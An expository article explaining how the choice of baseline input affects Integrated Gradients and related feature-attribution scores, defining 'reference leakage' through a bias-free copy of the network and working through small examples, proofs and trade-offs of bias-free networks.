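# Reference leakage in attribution: how a baseline input can enter a network's computations and distort the scores

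## Attribution scores and the baseline they are measured from

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a neural network. An attribution method takes the network and one input and returns an attribution score for every feature of that input, such as each pixel of an image or each entry in a patient's record. The score is a number for how much the feature contributed to the output on that input. Many common methods compute it by comparing the input with a second input, the baseline, which stands for "no information". The baseline is often a black image for photographs and a row of zeros for tabular data. Some papers call it the reference input, and it is written as r below.

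A baseline is still an input, and a network may react to its values. Part of the features' effect can then appear to be already present at the baseline, so no feature gets credit for it. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised this concern in a few lines of an appendix to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*. "Reference leakage" is a descriptive label for it, not an established term.

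### What a layer computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a linear layer, every neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a bias term, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns the incoming list a into Wᵀa + b. Each entry of the result is a neuron's pre-activation, its value before a nonlinear function acts on it. A common nonlinear function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

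Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a network small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)

The example network has one feature, x, and one hidden neuron. That neuron has weight -1 and bias term 1, so its pre-activation is 1 - x. The output layer multiplies the neuron's value by -1 and adds a bias term of 1. At x = 0 the pre-activation is 1, ReLU leaves it at 1, and the output is 0. At x = 1 the pre-activation is 0 and the output is 1. At x = 2 the pre-activation is -1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is 1. So the output equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. The prediction to explain is the output at x = 2.

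### Why "contributed" needs a comparison

To measure how much each feature contributes to a linear model's output, practitioners routinely multiply the feature's coefficient by its value. The closest equivalent in a neural network is to multiply the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to the feature) by the feature's value. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and x's score for that output of 1 is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

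Sundararajan and colleagues treated this as disqualifying and proposed an axiom, Sensitivity(a), which requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and the network's outputs on them differ. Larger networks can have flat stretches too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plotted the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, on a series of images running from a baseline to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose early and then levelled off, so the gradient at the photograph gave little information about how the network had reached its output.

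The objection to the gradient already relied on a starting point, x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that blame generally relies on one, because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, usually implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) compares this to the speed of a car, which is meaningful only relative to something treated as stationary, usually the road, and people rarely state that reference.

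In cooperative game theory, the source of much of the mathematics of attribution, a participant is either in a coalition or out of it. Most trained models, however, cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A missing feature therefore has to be replaced with some number, and that number may have a meaning of its own. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a health model that has blood sugar among its features, where a value of zero represents a patient in mortal danger rather than a missing measurement.

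### Integrated Gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues built on this reasoning, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. A July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still ranks it as the most widely used of the path methods, which all accumulate gradients along some route between the two points. The score of feature i is

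$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; r) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point r + α(x - r) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At every point on the line, the method takes the gradient of the output with respect to feature i. The integral is the average of those gradients, and the factor in front, x_i - r_i, is the feature's change from baseline to input. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum to within 5 per cent of the integral.

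The first baseline for the one-neuron network at x = 2 is r = 0, so the sliding point is 2α. The slope of f is 1 over the first half of the route, where 2α is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. The distance from the baseline to x is 2, so the score of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

When r = 1, the sliding point is 1 + α, which stays on the flat stretch, so the average slope and the score are both 0. (The curve has no slope at its corner, x = 1, but a single point doesn't affect an integral.) A baseline of 0.5 gives an intermediate score of 0.5, because the slope is 1 over the first third of a path of length 1.5 and 0 over the rest.

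The network, input and output are the same in all three cases, but x gets credit for the entire output with one baseline and for none of it with another. Each score correctly gives the rise of the curve between its baseline and x = 2. A reader who takes the score of 0 to mean that x did not matter is misinterpreting it.

### Completeness and missingness

Two properties recur in arguments about baselines. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the output on the input minus the output at the baseline:

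$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x; r) = f(x) - f(r)$$

Integrated Gradients scores sum to f(x) - f(r), which follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the output at r + α(x - r). The derivative of g is the sum, over all features i, of the gradient with respect to feature i times x_i - r_i. Integrating this derivative from 0 to 1 gives g(1) - g(0), which is f(x) - f(r), and integrating the sum feature by feature gives the scores. This property and close relatives of it are also called summation-to-delta, efficiency or local accuracy.

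The proof holds for any baseline. In the running example, the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 all satisfy completeness because f(r) is 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Developers can use completeness to detect a sum with too few points, as Sundararajan and colleagues advised, but not to detect a bad baseline. Completeness also shows that the missing credit is f(r), the network's output at the baseline, which is left out of the sum and assigned to no feature, and at r = 1 this is the whole output.

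Missingness requires a feature that equals its baseline value to score zero. Lundberg and Lee introduced it as a condition on explanations with an on/off switch for each feature, where a feature that is switched off must have no effect. With a baseline, a feature is off when x_i = r_i. Integrated Gradients always meets the condition because it multiplies each feature's score by x_i - r_i, so the score is zero even if the network relies heavily on that feature's value.

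Sarpong and Commey work through the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ equals its baseline value and scores 0, while x₂ scores 1. The output would be 0 if either feature were 0, but the second set of scores gives all the credit to x₂. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid relative to their baselines. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the scores (0, 1) are easy to misread as showing that the network needs only x₂ to output 1.

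"Missingness" has a second use in this literature. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to the baseline. A baseline has "basic missingness" for a class if the network's output for that class is close to neutral. Below, missingness always means the condition on scores.

### The 2017 advice on choosing a baseline

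Sundararajan and colleagues knew that their method left the baseline open, and they offered two pieces of advice.

One was to check that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero. If f(r) is about 0, then by completeness the scores add up to about f(x), and a user can read them as a division of the output among the features without considering the baseline. In the running example, r = 0 passes this check and r = 1 fails it. The check takes a single run of the network, and people still rely on it. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecular graphs, justifies an all-zero baseline on the grounds that all 14 of its networks detect no pattern in it.

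A baseline needs more than a near-zero output. Sundararajan and colleagues explained why with an adversarial example, an image altered very slightly to fool a network. For example, a picture of a microscope could be altered until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The picture would then meet the near-zero requirement as a baseline for explaining an elephant prediction, but traces of its many edges and shapes can appear in the attribution scores. The product x₁x₂ is a simpler example. Its output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the two baselines give different scores.

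So they also asked for a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, so that the scores would reflect properties of the input alone, "and not of the baseline". For object recognition they recommended a black image, though they granted that an image of pure noise signifies the absence of objects just as well. For text they recommended setting every embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) to zero. No real sentence has all-zero embeddings, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the extreme of unimportance. In their baseline for a translation system, however, they kept the usual embeddings for the start and end markers and zeroed only the rest.

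Later authors have responded to the advice in different ways. Cui and Fan reject the near-zero check. They gave a black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, and it still produced boxes and class scores. In their view, the check looked sound in 2017 because image classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities and pushes most of them towards zero. Box coordinates don't pass through such a function. Cui and Fan would let the user pick any baseline, as long as everyone reads the scores as explaining the difference between two outputs. This position is consistent and resolves the paradox in the running example, but it leaves the reader to interpret the scores. Geiger and colleagues keep the requirement of a near-neutral output, but for medical images they also want a baseline that could be a real scan and is close to the patient's own. Morasso,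 Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also start from neutrality, and note that baselines that are neutral for a network can still lead to very different scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised an early form of the concern about leakage when they asked for a baseline with no signal. They saw that a baseline can have contents that reach the scores, and that the output at the baseline need not reveal this. They gave examples of signal-free inputs but no procedure for recognising one. They counted a black image as signal-free because it shows no objects to a person, but the network's neurons may still be active when it receives that image. In the one-neuron network, for example, the bias term alone sets the hidden neuron to 1 when the input is zero. Dejl and colleagues later stated the concern in terms of the network itself,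 which may use the baseline's values in its computations and so mask their effect on the prediction.

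## What it means for a baseline to leak

Dejl and colleagues (FAccT, June 2025) raise the concern when answering a frequently asked question about which reference input to use. For continuous tabular data, they list zeros, means and medians as common choices and consider zero slightly more principled. One reason is that a copy of the network without bias terms, given a zero input, outputs zero in regression tasks and equal probabilities for all classes in classification tasks. Completeness then ensures that the scores explain every change from that neutral output.

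Their other reason, given in a single sentence, is that only a zero baseline guarantees that the model uses none of the baseline's values in its computations, "potentially masking their effect on the prediction". They support this with no proof, example or experiment. They then note that all-zero inputs often look nothing like real data, so a mean or median may be the better choice. They also don't define "uses" or "masking", which makes the concern hard to assess.

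Reference leakage is defined using M_ref, a copy of the network that keeps the original weights and nonlinear functions but has every bias term set to zero. If those functions map zero to zero, as ReLU does, any activity in the copy must come from its input. Reference leakage occurs when the copy runs on the baseline r and at least one neuron receives a non-zero product of a weight and an incoming value. The definition uses the individual products rather than their sum because positive and negative products can cancel.

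A leaking baseline can mask an effect of a feature on the prediction, meaning that the effect is missing from the feature's score because the baseline already produces or removes it. Leakage depends only on the network and the baseline, so a developer can check for it before choosing an input to explain. Masking also depends on the input and the feature. A leaking baseline masks nothing if, for example, its values reach only neurons that don't influence the output.

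The one-neuron network f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x) shows why the definition uses the bias-free copy. At r = 0, the hidden neuron is active only because of its bias term. In the copy, which computes -ReLU(-x), the neuron receives 0, so this baseline does not leak. At r = 1, the copy's neuron receives -1, so the baseline leaks. ReLU turns the -1 into 0 and the copy outputs 0, so the leak can't be detected from its output alone.

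### The linear case

Leakage is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. For any baseline r,

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot(x - r) + w\cdot r$$

The slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ - rᵢ). These scores add up to w·(x - r), so no feature gets credit for w·r, the contribution of the baseline's own values. The same formula holds for Shapley values, which average the change a feature makes over every order in which features can join the input. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive it for independent features, with each feature's mean in place of rᵢ.

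Take M(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 at the input (4, 2), where the output is 8 + 6 + 1 = 15. Three baselines divide it as follows:

| Baseline r | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Bias term | Bias-free copy's output at r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| (3, -2) | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

With the zero baseline, each feature's score is its full product of weight and value. With the baseline (3, 2), 12 of the 15 units are in the bias-free copy's output at the baseline instead of in the scores. The score of x₁ loses six units, because a value of 3 already contributes 2 × 3, and the score of x₂ loses the other six, which are its whole contribution. With (3, -2), the baseline's two products are 6 and -6, so the copy outputs zero, but the score of x₁ is still six units lower than with the zero baseline, and the score of x₂ is six units higher.

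A trained network can show the same shift. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples generated from Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, then computed scores for 1,000 new examples. X₂ has a mean of 2, so in a perfectly fitted network its scores average 2 with a zero baseline. When Koenen and Wright switched the Integrated Gradients baseline from zeros to the feature means, the scores of X₂, X₃ and X₄ shifted. The baseline value for X₁ hardly changed because its mean is zero. They concluded that a feature with a large score under one baseline can look irrelevant under another.

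### What a nonlinear neuron adds

In a linear model, the baseline value of x₂ does not affect the score of x₁. Anyone who knows the weights and the baseline can also undo the masking by adding wᵢrᵢ back to each score. Neither is true in general in a network with nonlinear functions, because the baseline also sets the point from which each neuron's change is measured.

A single neuron without a bias term computes h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so its output at the input (2, -1) is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 along the path of Integrated Gradients. ReLU passes on all of this rise, so the scores are 2 for x₁ and -1 for x₂.

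With the baseline (0, -3), the pre-activation rises from -3 to 1 along the path. ReLU outputs zero for the first three quarters of the path, until the pre-activation becomes positive, so its average slope is 1/4. Both features increase by 2, x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from -3 to -1, so each scores 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

The baseline value of x₁ is 0 in both cases, but its score falls from 2 to 0.5. The baseline value of -3 for x₂ puts the neuron three units below its threshold, so part of the increase in x₁ only brings the neuron back to the threshold. The output at both baselines is 0, so the scores sum to 1 either way. CAFE, the attribution method that Dejl and colleagues propose, makes this starting point explicit by taking it from the bias-free copy.

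### Related problems

Leakage is easy to confuse with missingness, the rule that a feature at its baseline value scores zero, but either can cause trouble without the other. With the baseline (3, 2), x₂ scores zero under that rule, and leakage makes the zero misleading because a value of 2 adds 6 to the output. But x₁ also loses six of its eight units to leakage, even though it is not at its baseline value. Conversely, with a baseline of zeros and no leakage, every black pixel scores zero even if the object in the picture is black, as *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) points out. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this to the requirement that the baseline be a possible input, which makes a feature that happens to have the baseline value look the same as a missing one.

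Many experiments show, more broadly, that scores are sensitive to the choice of baseline. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, report this for tabular data. For images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) rates attributions for 500 ImageNet photographs on DiffID, a quality measure where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with an image of zeros, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's new method reversed that order, scoring 0.35, 0.32 and 0.31 with the same three baselines. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and finds that their effects on the stability of the scores depend on the network. On one of its quality measures, random noise did better than zeros for the image classifier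 EVA-02 (0.62 against 0.59) but worse for ResNet101 (0.46 against 0.49).

Differences like these show that the baseline matters, but not why it matters or that zero is the safe choice. Baselines can also agree without being safe. In the one-neuron network at x = 2, the baselines 1 and 1.5 both leak, and both give x a score of 0.

A baseline can also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with a feature X₃ that always equals X₁ times X₂. Replacing X₃ alone creates an input that can't occur, and the model's output there may have little to do with what it learned. Avoiding this problem often makes leakage worse, and vice versa. For example, a patient record full of zeros doesn't leak but resembles no patient, and using a real patient's record instead usually introduces leakage.

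Preprocessing complicates this trade-off. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. In its original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state in its long-run behaviour. Once a developer subtracts each variable's mean, as is common before training, a vector of zeros stands for the average state. Whether a baseline leaks therefore depends on the numbers that reach the first layer, not on the raw measurements.

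Label leakage is a different problem, in which the training data contain a feature that gives away the answer. For example, a model that should predict a diagnosis might be trained on records that list a drug doctors prescribe only after making that diagnosis. Label leakage affects what the network learns, while reference leakage arises later, when someone explains the trained network, and doesn't change its predictions.

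### The argument that leakage distorts scores

The case against leaking baselines can be set out in steps:

1. By completeness, no feature gets credit for anything in f(r).
2. If r leaks, part of f(r) can come from the baseline's own values and not from the bias terms alone.
3. The explained input has some of the same effects. In the linear example, x₁ = 4 adds 8 units to the output, and 6 of them are already there at x₁ = 3.
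4. A feature's score should report everything that the feature adds to the output.
5. The scores therefore misstate what the features do.

These steps describe credit that goes missing from the total. They differ slightly for the ReLU neuron, where the total stays the same but the baseline changes how it is divided among the features.

Running the bias-free copy settles whether r leaks. The claim that x₁ "adds 8 units" is less certain. It is exact in a linear model with a natural zero, but in other models there may be no single number for what a feature adds. In the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), for example, each feature adds 1 if the other is present and 0 if the other is absent. Even the figure of 8 is measured relative to x₁ = 0.

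Step 4 is a view about what scores are for, not a mathematical claim, and much of the literature rejects it.

### The contrastive objection

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that a set of scores explains a prediction in contrast to one or more reference inputs, and they allow any input as a reference. They draw on psychology research finding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, to explain why software gave a student's essay a B+, they would compare the essay with those that received an A-, the next grade up, rather than with the entire pool. Kumar and colleagues phrase the resulting question as "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?"

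On this view, a non-zero baseline hides nothing. M outputs 15 at (4, 2) and 13 at (3, 2), and the scores 2 and 0 correctly explain that difference. x₂ is the same in both inputs, so it can't explain why the outputs differ. The 12 units are still accounted for, because a full report lists f(r) = 13 as the starting point to which the scores are added.

The objection also means that zero has no special status, since using a zero baseline is also a comparison, often one that nobody has in mind. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting heart trace as the baseline, on the grounds that rest is a neutral state of the body. An all-zero trace would be a flat line. Higgs and colleagues see an advantage in choosing a baseline explicitly because it makes the comparison clear. They suggest that a forecaster might compare a forecast with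 a reference forecast or with the average climate for that day.

A loan model in *The Explanation Game* shows how features that score zero against one comparison group can score above zero against a better-chosen one. The model, built from decision trees, gave a high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, and the applicant was rejected. Relative to all applications, whose average default score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while credit score, income and debt relative to income scored 0.00. Relative to accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, those three features scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly consider the second comparison more apt because a rejected applicant has little use for a comparison with other rejected applicants.

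### Which readers a leaking baseline misleads

The objection holds for a reader who wants the contrast. An applicant who asks why the model treated her differently from accepted applicants needs scores that explain that difference, and scores from a zero baseline would explain a different one. But she has to know which baseline input was used, because two baselines can produce the same output and still give different scores. The ReLU neuron outputs 1 for the actual input and 0 for both baselines, yet the scores are 2 and -1 with one baseline and 0.5 and 0.5 with the other.

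Other readers take a score as the total effect of a feature. They will conclude from the 0 for x₂ that x₂ does not matter, although lowering it from 2 to 0 would reduce the output by 6. The sign can also mislead them. Morasso and colleagues want it to show which way a change in the feature moves the prediction. A positive score for the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, would then mean that a larger volume moves the prediction towards health. With a baseline of 5 for x₁, the value 4 scores -2, although raising x₁ always raises M's output. The score is correct because 4 gives a lower output than 5, but a reader who overlooks the baseline will conclude that raising x₁ lowers the output.

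There is some evidence that people misread scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others of data scientists who used SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley-based scores. Many participants did not accurately understand what its output represented but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. The study shows misreading in general, not how often people mistake a contrast for a total. The loan example is more relevant, because Merrick and Taly themselves warn that the comparison with all applications would mislead people into thinking that credit score, income and debt were unimportant to the rejection. So even under a contrastive account, a baseline can make a feature look irrelevant to the question a reader cares about.

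For readers who want total effects, however, preventing leakage is only part of the solution. The example model can also be written as

$$M(x) = 2(x_1 - 3) + 3(x_2 - 2) + 13$$

If a developer subtracts 3 and 2 from the features before they enter the network, the old baseline (3, 2) becomes (0, 0) and no longer leaks. The scores are still 2 and 0, because the 12 units have moved into the bias term, which is now 13. By the definition of leakage, only the original version leaks, even though both versions give the same predictions and scores. To recover the 8 and 6, the reader needs both a baseline that does not leak and features for which zero means "none".

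## Why a zero input in a network without bias terms cannot leak

A baseline of zeros cannot leak, whatever the weights are, as long as every nonlinear function in the network maps 0 to 0. Every other baseline leaks in at least some networks. Dejl and colleagues did not prove either point, but both proofs are short.

### The proof for zero

Give the bias-free copy M_ref a baseline of zeros. The first layer multiplies each entry by a weight, so every product is 0 and every pre-activation is 0. The nonlinear function, written φ here, leaves those zeros unchanged. The second layer then starts from a list of zeros, just as the first layer did, and the argument repeats up to the output. For any layer with weights W that receives the list a = 0,

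$$\varphi(W^\top a) = \varphi(0) = 0$$

No neuron receives a non-zero product of a weight and an incoming value, so the baseline does not leak.

The copy's regression output or class scores are also 0, which gives the neutral prediction that Dejl and colleagues want as a starting point.

The proof concerns only the copy, so the original network can keep its bias terms, as 1 - ReLU(1 - x) does.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives an early form of this argument in an appendix, as one possible justification for the usual zero baseline. If a network has no bias terms and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, a zero input produces an output of zero for every class. Elsewhere the paper notes that all hidden neurons are then zero too, and uses this to show that two attribution methods give identical scores in such networks.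 It still describes the zero baseline as reasonable "although arbitrary".

### Why no other baseline is safe in every network

Suppose some entry rᵢ of the baseline is not 0. Any first-layer neuron with a non-zero weight w on feature i receives the non-zero product w × rᵢ, so the baseline leaks. Since a network can have such a weight on any feature, no baseline other than zero is safe in all networks.

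The leak can also reach the output. If a linear model's weights equal the entries of a nonzero baseline r, its output at the baseline is r₁² + r₂² + …, which is positive. When the input equals the baseline, every feature scores 0, although the features produce that whole output.

Every non-zero baseline leaks if each feature has at least one non-zero weight in the first layer. Most trained networks meet this condition, because training usually starts from random weights and rarely leaves all of a feature's weights at exactly 0. If a network doesn't use a feature at all, for example because a developer pruned its connections, the baseline can give that feature any value without leaking.

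Some non-zero baselines leak but still leave every neuron at zero. Dejl and colleagues use a small network that computes XNOR, a logical function that is 1 when two binary inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At the baseline (1, 1), both pre-activations are 0, so both hidden neurons are at zero and the copy outputs 0, as it does at (0, 0). The same happens with any baseline whose two entries are equal. A larger network also has nonzero baselines like this whenever its first layer has fewer neurons than the input has features, because Wᵀr = 0 then has more unknowns than equations.

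If "safe" means only that the baseline activates no neuron, (1, 1) is safe in this network, but it can still change the scores. Take the input (1, 0), where the network outputs 0. The output is 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the Integrated Gradients scores must add up to -1 with either baseline. From (0, 0), only x₁ changes, so x₁ scores -1 and x₂ scores 0. From (1, 1), only x₂ changes, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores -1.

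The baseline (1, 1) leaks under the definition of leakage, because each hidden neuron receives a 1 and a -1 that cancel only until one feature moves away from its baseline value. However, the XNOR function stays the same if 0 and 1 are swapped, so the only reason to prefer one set of scores over the other is how the features are coded.

### Which networks meet the conditions

The proof holds only if every part of the copy outputs zeros when its input is all zeros. The table lists what common parts output for a zero input once the bias terms are removed from the linear layers.

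| Part of the network | Output for a zero input | Does the proof hold? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh | 0 | Yes |
| GELU, swish | 0 | Yes |
| Maximum or average pooling | 0 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | No |
| Softplus | ln 2, about 0.69 | No |
| Batch normalisation | A stored constant | Only without that constant |
| Layer normalisation | Its learned shift | Only without the shift |
| Attention | 0 | Yes |
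| Learned tokens | The token's own values | Only if they count as bias terms |

GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in transformers, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 0 this gives 0 × 0.5 = 0. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has no such factor of z and gives 0.5 at z = 0.

Suppose two sigmoid neurons feed a third neuron through weights of 2 and 4. With a zero input and no bias terms, each sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5, so the third neuron receives 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. This 3 comes from the sigmoid function, not the baseline's values, and acts like a bias term. Dejl and colleagues describe CAFE as readily applicable to networks with sigmoid or softplus functions, but in those networks a zero baseline no longer guarantees a neutral output.

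There is a simple repair. A developer can subtract the function's value at zero and add the missing amount to the next layer's bias term:

$$W^\top \varphi(z) + b = W^\top\big(\varphi(z) - \varphi(0)\big) + \big(b + W^\top \varphi(0)\big)$$

The predictions stay the same, and the new function φ(z) - φ(0) passes through the origin. Setting the new bias term to zero then gives a copy that meets the conditions. A developer who hasn't trained the network yet can also choose tanh. *Towards better understanding* reports that fully connected networks with tanh, sigmoid and softplus each reached 98.1 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, and the ReLU version reached 97.9 per cent.

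#### Normalisation layers

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of a batch of examples, and afterwards it uses stored values of both. With stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with a learned scale α and shift β, it computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(y) = \alpha\,\frac{y - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

At y = 0, batch normalisation outputs β - αμ/σ, which does not depend on the input and so acts as a bias term. With α = 1, μ = 3, σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the output is -1. A developer who looks only for parameters labelled "bias" may set β to zero and leave the mean in place, which moves the output further from zero, to -1.5. Merging the batch normalisation into the preceding linear layer first is safer because it puts the whole constant in one bias term.

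Layer normalisation uses a similar formula but takes the mean and standard deviation from the current list of values. For a list of zeros, the mean is 0 and a small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero, so the layer outputs β alone. Removing β is therefore enough to make the output zero. CAFE, however, treats the mean and variance as constants when it passes scores through the layer. If those constants come from the explained input, the subtracted mean again acts as a bias term, and the copy has to leave it out.

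#### Attention and learned tokens

In a transformer, attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of token vectors. If every vector is zero, all those products are 0, so the softmax gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n. The average is still zero because these weights multiply zero vectors. The linear layers inside the attention block often have bias terms, which the copy must also drop.

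Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on FT-Transformers, which are transformers for tabular data. These turn each feature into a vector and put a learned vector, the CLS token, in front. The CLS token is the same for every input and generally not zero, so it would activate the network even if a patient's record contained only zeros. Dejl and colleagues therefore treat it as a bias vector. They set it to zero in the copy and count its effect towards the score for bias terms rather than towards any feature. The same reasoning applies to position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each word's place in a text.

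### Two ways to remove bias terms

CAFE removes bias terms only from the copy of the network that it uses to compute the comparison point. The network being explained keeps its bias terms, so its predictions don't change, and CAFE reports the effect of those terms in separate scores. Nobody has to train the copy or check its accuracy, because its predictions aren't used.

However, the copy may behave very differently from the network. In the XNOR example the difference is small, because the copy computes -|x₁ - x₂|, which is always 1 lower than the network's output. But the copy of 1 - ReLU(1 - x) outputs 0 for every positive x, while the network's output rises from 0 to 1. This copy is a poor guide to the network, even though the zero baseline is neutral for it.

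The other option is to build the explained network itself without bias terms. The network and its copy are then identical. Methods that never construct a copy, such as Integrated Gradients, also have the guarantee when they start from a zero input. Omitting the bias terms may reduce accuracy, because the restriction now applies to the model that makes the predictions.

### Homogeneous networks

Removing the bias terms can also make attribution much cheaper. In a ReLU network without them, doubling the input doubles every pre-activation, and ReLU passes the doubling on, so the output doubles too. In general,

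$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \ge 0$$

A network with this property is homogeneous. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline then needs only one gradient. The proof starts by taking the slope of both sides with respect to feature i. The left side gives α times the gradient at αx, and the right side gives α times the gradient at x. Dividing by α shows that the two gradients are equal for every α above 0. The gradient is therefore the same all the way from the baseline to the input, and its average is simply its value at the input:

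$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; 0) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is the feature's value multiplied by the gradient, the simple method that failed on the flat stretch of 1 - ReLU(1 - x). A homogeneous network's output cannot level off between zero and the input, because it changes in proportion to the distance from zero along that line. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (2, -1), the gradient is 1 for both features, so the formula scores them 2 and -1, the same as the full integral.

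Hesse and colleagues also cover functions that satisfy F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for some k ≥ 1. For these functions, a feature's score is its value times its gradient, divided by k. The product x₁x₂ has k = 2, so at (1, 1) each feature scores 1/2, as before.

Homogeneity is a stricter condition than the one that prevents leakage. ReLU and leaky ReLU satisfy it because each consists of two straight lines that meet at the origin. Tanh does not, since tanh(2) is about 0.96 while twice tanh(1) is about 1.52. A tanh network without bias terms therefore does not leak with a zero baseline, but computing its attributions still requires the full integral.

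Hesse and colleagues checked the formula on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In three ordinary networks, value times gradient differed from Integrated Gradients by 79 to 98 per cent on average. In versions trained without bias terms, the difference was between 0.0 and 1.2 per cent. They attribute this remaining difference to approximating the integral numerically.

### What bias-free networks cost

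A homogeneous network can represent fewer functions than a network with biases. With a single feature, its output is one straight line for positive values and another for negative values, and both pass through zero. It cannot compute 1 - ReLU(1 - x), and it cannot place a threshold at a temperature of 38 degrees unless the developer shifts the feature so that 38 becomes 0. It also cannot compute XNOR with the usual 0/1 coding, because XNOR is 1 at (0, 0) and the network's output there is always 0.

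A homogeneous classifier also picks the same class for an input and for any positive multiple of it. This can be useful for photographs. When Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast of ImageNet images, an ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free version's did not change. The property is harder to defend for medical records. If zero stands for the average patient, someone slightly above average on every measurement gets the same most likely diagnosis as someone ten times as far above average.

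But the measured loss of accuracy was small. The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | With bias terms | Without bias terms |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 |

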